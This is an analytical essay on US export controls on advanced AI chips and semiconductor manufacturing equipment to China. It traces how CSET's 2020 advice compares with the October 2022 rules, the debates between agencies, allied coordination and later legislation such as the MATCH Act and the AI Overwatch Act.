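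IAPS is more positive, and says the controls have "significantly set back" China's production of AI chips. This is compatible with what Reinsch and colleagues found, because IAPS is talking about how many AI chips China can make now, and they are mostly talking about who will sell equipment in China later. The controls may have delayed China's AI chip production but strengthened Chinese competitors in etching or cleaning tools. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how long China needs to build its own lithography machines, and on how much a lead in AI matters in the meantime.

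The two sides are closer on allies than they look. Reinsch and colleagues want the United States to limit further unilateral controls and offer allies incentives to join a common system. Allen warns that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. The Select Committee found that toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules on American toolmakers. Flynn's market shares would lead one to expect this when the largest supplier imposes stricter controls than the others.

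### The MATCH Act

Congress has been considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to match American controls on equipment. The Select Committee recommended something similar in October 2025. It wanted to extend the ban on newer immersion DUV machines to older ones, for all of China, not just named companies. If the Netherlands and Japan would not agree, it wanted Washington to impose the ban through the foreign direct product rule, on the ground that Dutch and Japanese machines contain chips made with American technology.

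The Dutch government and the European Union have objected to the bill. The Netherlands would bear much of the cost because many of ASML's DUV machines go to China. Forcing the Dutch to comply would also be very different from the coordinated controls that Khan and Flynn had in mind, although they never explained what to do if an ally refused.

In July 2026, while the MATCH Act was under discussion, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures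 for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last that three export-control bills needed to join the package. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had not published the final text by 4 December, so the package's treatment of equipment was still uncertain. If Congress bans the chips but leaves the older DUV machines on sale, it will have restricted chips before equipment, the order Flynn advised against.

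## How far the report shaped the controls of October 2022

The Biden administration had already departed from that order on 7 October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them at the same time. Several of Flynn's former colleagues held senior White House posts by then. The equipment rules look much like what CSET had proposed, but the chip rules do not.

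### What the rules did

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips that met two conditions. The first was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because developers train large AI systems on many chips linked together. The second was that its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handled, was at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second exactly meets that threshold. Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip, or a computer containing one, to China, and officials would normally refuse to grant it.

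The equipment controls depended mainly on which factory would use the equipment. Exporters needed a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they knew it would help make chips at an advanced factory in China. A factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nm or below, DRAM memory at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, but would decide case by case if the owner was from the United States or a listed partner country.

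BIS also listed some machines that exporters needed a licence to send anywhere in China. All of them were for deposition, the step that lays thin films of material on a wafer. Exporters also needed a licence to supply China's own toolmakers.

The restrictions on "US persons" applied to American citizens, residents and companies, even when they dealt in foreign goods that the export rules did not otherwise cover. An American engineer now needed a licence to service a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese factory. Khan had thought China's toolmakers mainly lacked know-how. Flynn's brief had not proposed any similar restriction on people.

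BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and one for goods for Chinese supercomputers. It also extended an existing rule to cover more foreign goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. These included the supercomputing centres in Wuxi and Guangzhou, home to the TaihuLight and Tianhe-2. Flynn had warned that a chip ban would lead China to design replacements, as he believed it had for the TaihuLight. The new rules made such replacements harder to produce, because foreign factories using American technology could not freely make them.

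### How they compare with the advice of 2020

| Subject | Advice from Flynn, and from Khan and Flynn | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI software | No new controls | No new controls |
| Chipmaking equipment | Strict controls, starting with photolithography machines for 45 nm and below | Normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories at 16/14 nm and below, or making advanced memory |
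| AI chips | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use | Normally refuse licences above a performance threshold, whatever the use |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Supply existing ones but refuse upgrades | Decide case by case |
| Allies | Act together | Act first and keep negotiating |

The rules covered software only if it was connected with the controlled chips, computers and machines, so PyTorch and TensorFlow remained uncontrolled. BIS also exempted "deemed exports" from its new licence requirement for advanced chips and equipment, so American companies did not need a licence under it to share the technology with Chinese employees in the United States. This avoided much of the harm to foreign researchers that Flynn had feared.

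On equipment, the rules adopted Flynn's main practical suggestion, that officials grant licences less readily. But Chinese factories making older chips kept much more access to equipment than Khan and Flynn had wanted. The new equipment list contained no photolithography machines, which had been Khan and Flynn's highest priority. The factory rule could block American parts and services for these machines, but the machines came from ASML and Nikon, so restricting them would depend mostly on the Dutch and Japanese governments.

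On 26 August, six weeks before the equipment controls, the government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia's disclosure of this caused some confusion until the October rules showed the whole policy, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The order of the controls does not matter much, because a Chinese company could hardly build a substitute industry in six weeks. Flynn worried about substitution mostly in the case where chips were banned but the machines stayed on sale, and the October rules restricted both.

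The controls differed more from Flynn's proposal in their aim. Flynn wanted China to keep buying advanced chips so that democracies could threaten to withhold them from particular users. The new policy withheld the best chips from everyone in China but still allowed sales of weaker ones. In justifying the limits on US persons, BIS wrote that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. If so, Flynn's plan to sell chips to peaceful buyers and refuse military buyers would have been hard to carry out.

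### Going ahead without the allies

The United States imposed the rules alone, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) said officials had consulted close allies. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands had been slow. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau, called acting alone a "down payment" to show the allies that the United States would bear some of the cost.

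The talks then sped up, and by the end of January 2023 both governments had agreed to follow, according to a September 2025 investigation by The Wire China. This is some evidence that Washington didn't have to wait for an agreement. But the three governments disagreed about which companies and tools to restrict and whether their citizens could service machines in China, and the American rules were stricter on every point. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said the Japanese government could accept losing sales in China but not a conflict with the United States. If Japan joined for that reason, it had little incentive to go further than it had to.

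### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's director when Flynn wrote the brief, became a deputy assistant to President Biden for technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became senior director for technology at the National Security Council. Several former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect of the controls. Khan and Ben Buchanan, another CSET researcher, also joined the administration. According to The Wire China, the group had instructions to begin work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. The controls on AI chips extended that plan.

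A 2026 Carnegie Endowment study of Biden's China strategy, based on interviews with 33 former officials, also describes a large role for CSET's alumni. In its account, the NSC's technology staff pushed for limits on both chips and chipmaking equipment, though it does not say that equipment came first. The staff settled their approach in an internal paper that senior officials approved in the summer of 2021.

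There is no good evidence that Flynn's brief itself caused the rules. Neither account mentions Flynn when describing how officials designed the controls, or lists him among the CSET staff who joined the government. Matheny and Khan surely knew the brief, but both had worked on equipment controls before it came out and could have brought the same ideas into government without it.

The rules did not come out of the consultation that Flynn's brief addressed, either. CSET (2019) had answered the Bureau's questions about emerging technologies in a letter to Matthew Borman, the Commerce official responsible for export controls. In 2022 the Bureau chose not to use the legal procedure for emerging technologies because it would have required public notice and comment first, and the Bureau said the need to counter China was too urgent for that.

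The case that CSET's work as a whole shaped the controls is much stronger. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. The Carnegie study credits their research with showing that China would find it very hard to make its own advanced chips, mainly because it lacked the expertise to build chipmaking machines. Flynn's whole argument for equipment controls rests on this premise.

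Still, both accounts rely heavily on former officials, who have reason to remember their own part as important. Carnegie warns that some of its interviewees may have exaggerated, and it thanks Chhabra in its acknowledgments. It is also possible that the administration hired people from CSET because its leaders already wanted controls. Those leaders may have been the source of the instructions during the transition, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed the work from early on.

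CSET's published work also explains the equipment controls better than the chip controls. Its *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* still recommended keeping China dependent on the United States and its allies for advanced chips. Khan and Flynn had proposed the same in 2020, and Khan then helped design controls that denied China the best chips. So some of the people who brought CSET's ideas into government had changed their minds about chips, or at least accepted a different policy.

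### What else pushed the government this way

Flynn's brief may only have anticipated controls that the government would have imposed anyway. The first Trump administration had put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the results were disappointing because suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which let it stop even TSMC in Taiwan from making chips for Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC and pressed the Dutch to block exports of EUV machines to China.

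By January 2021, the government had the legal tools and had already tried controlling equipment. Some further controls were likely under any president. But the earlier measures targeted particular companies or a single kind of machine, and CSET and the Commission had argued for the large step from those to rules for a whole country's advanced chip industry.

The Commission's influence is hard to separate from CSET's. Matheny had belonged to both bodies. The Commission's final report, published in 2021, recommended export controls on China. Chris McGuire, the Commission's research director, then joined the NSC and worked with Chhabra to find the choke points in the chip supply chain and the legal means of controlling them. McGuire told The Wire China that the Trump administration had shown that the government had the tools to cut China off.

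The Pentagon worried that China's military was catching up, which made officials keener to deny it the most advanced processors. BIS's official justification also focused on surveillance and military uses, including nuclear weapons design and hypersonic missiles. Flynn had mentioned security and human rights too, but this argument was more urgent than his and counted against waiting to see how China used the chips.

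The crisis over Taiwan affected the date of the controls more than their content. In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. One official told the Carnegie researchers that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". But an initial plan had been ready since late 2021, and Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China. Officials were also hurrying to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production.

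### The Treasury's case for dependence

Agencies agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department favoured stricter rules. The Treasury argued most strongly for restraint, with some support from Commerce and the US Trade Representative.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials thought a chip ban would push China to build its own industry until it nearly matched the United States and no longer needed American products. If China kept using American chips, Washington would have more leverage in negotiations over AI.

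This is close to what Flynn had written about chips. The main difference is that Flynn believed equipment controls could keep China from making its own advanced chips for a long time, while the Treasury expected China to catch up regardless. The Treasury saw chip sales as a way to keep some influence over China, while Flynn wanted to combine them with equipment controls to stop China from becoming independent in chipmaking.

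The NSC's staff answered that continued sales would not keep China dependent, because Xi Jinping was already trying to replace foreign chips. They said the chips would meanwhile help China's military develop AI. This objection also applies to Flynn's case for selling chips, but it does not fully account for Chinese companies, which might have kept preferring Nvidia's chips for as long as they could buy them.

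NSC officials also believed that AI systems would keep improving rapidly as developers used more computing power, so a small restriction imposed early could have large effects later. The US government had previously aimed to stay about two generations ahead in chips, but officials came to think this lead was too small because a developer could combine enough older chips to match the computing power of newer ones. In September 2022 Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

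Biden sided with the NSC. This decision went against CSET's 2020 position on chips, even though CSET alumni were among the main people arguing for the NSC's side. The Treasury, which Carnegie does not connect with CSET, had defended a position closer to Flynn's advice.

Chipmakers also fought the restrictions, and one NSC official called Nvidia's lobbying a "scorched-earth campaign". Carnegie says equipment makers were generally more supportive because they sold less in China. That is hard to reconcile with their large Chinese sales, or with complaints by Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research that the rules put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. One person familiar with those companies' discussions told The Wire China that the companies had cooperated just enough to persuade officials to write narrow rules, which let them keep doing a lot of business in China.

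### The chip controls since 2022

Nvidia soon designed two weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. The 2022 controls applied only to chips that met thresholds for both computing performance and connection speed, so slowing a chip's connections to other chips was enough to escape them. In October 2023 BIS changed the test to consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 and H800 to China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had wanted to let Nvidia sell something very similar to the A800, but the other agencies and the White House overruled her.

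The same update covered foreign facilities owned by companies headquartered in China, which could otherwise have put restricted chips in their own data centres abroad. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which restricted high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. Each of these changes moved the controls further from Flynn's idea of selling chips to most Chinese buyers.

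In 2025 the second Trump administration first stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, another chip weak enough to avoid the earlier controls, and then in August agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. AMD got the same terms for a similar chip. Trump also said he might allow a weakened version of Nvidia's next generation of chips. Khan objected that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, and that unlimited sales would therefore amount to cancelling the chip controls.

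The H20 deal looks a little like Flynn's policy, because China would keep buying American chips. But Flynn wanted to use those sales to influence how China used AI, while the administration was using them to raise money and as part of a trade negotiation. Nvidia said the earlier controls had enriched Huawei, which matches Flynn's warning about substitution, but the company had a great deal to gain from ending those controls.

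The negotiations also exposed a weakness in using dependence as leverage. In May 2025 Washington restricted exports of chip-design software to retaliate against China for suspending exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets. It lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. Flynn's brief had not considered what would happen if China used a choke point of its own. The AI Overwatch Act, if Congress passes it, would limit the president's freedom to trade away chip controls.

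### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese companies kept buying American AI chips in large numbers after the controls took effect. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. Much of the controls' early effect was therefore on which chips Chinese developers could buy and how fast their supply grew compared with American companies' supply.

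American officials disagreed about how severe China's chip shortage was. According to The Wire China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that Chinese factories could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than the country needed. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, called the supply of advanced chips China's biggest constraint in AI and thought the H20 deal would ease it. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, criticised the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export.

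A shortage of chips may not lower the quality of a company's best model, because the company can give that model most of its computing power and also learn from American models through distillation. The shortage is more likely to limit how many people the company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run.
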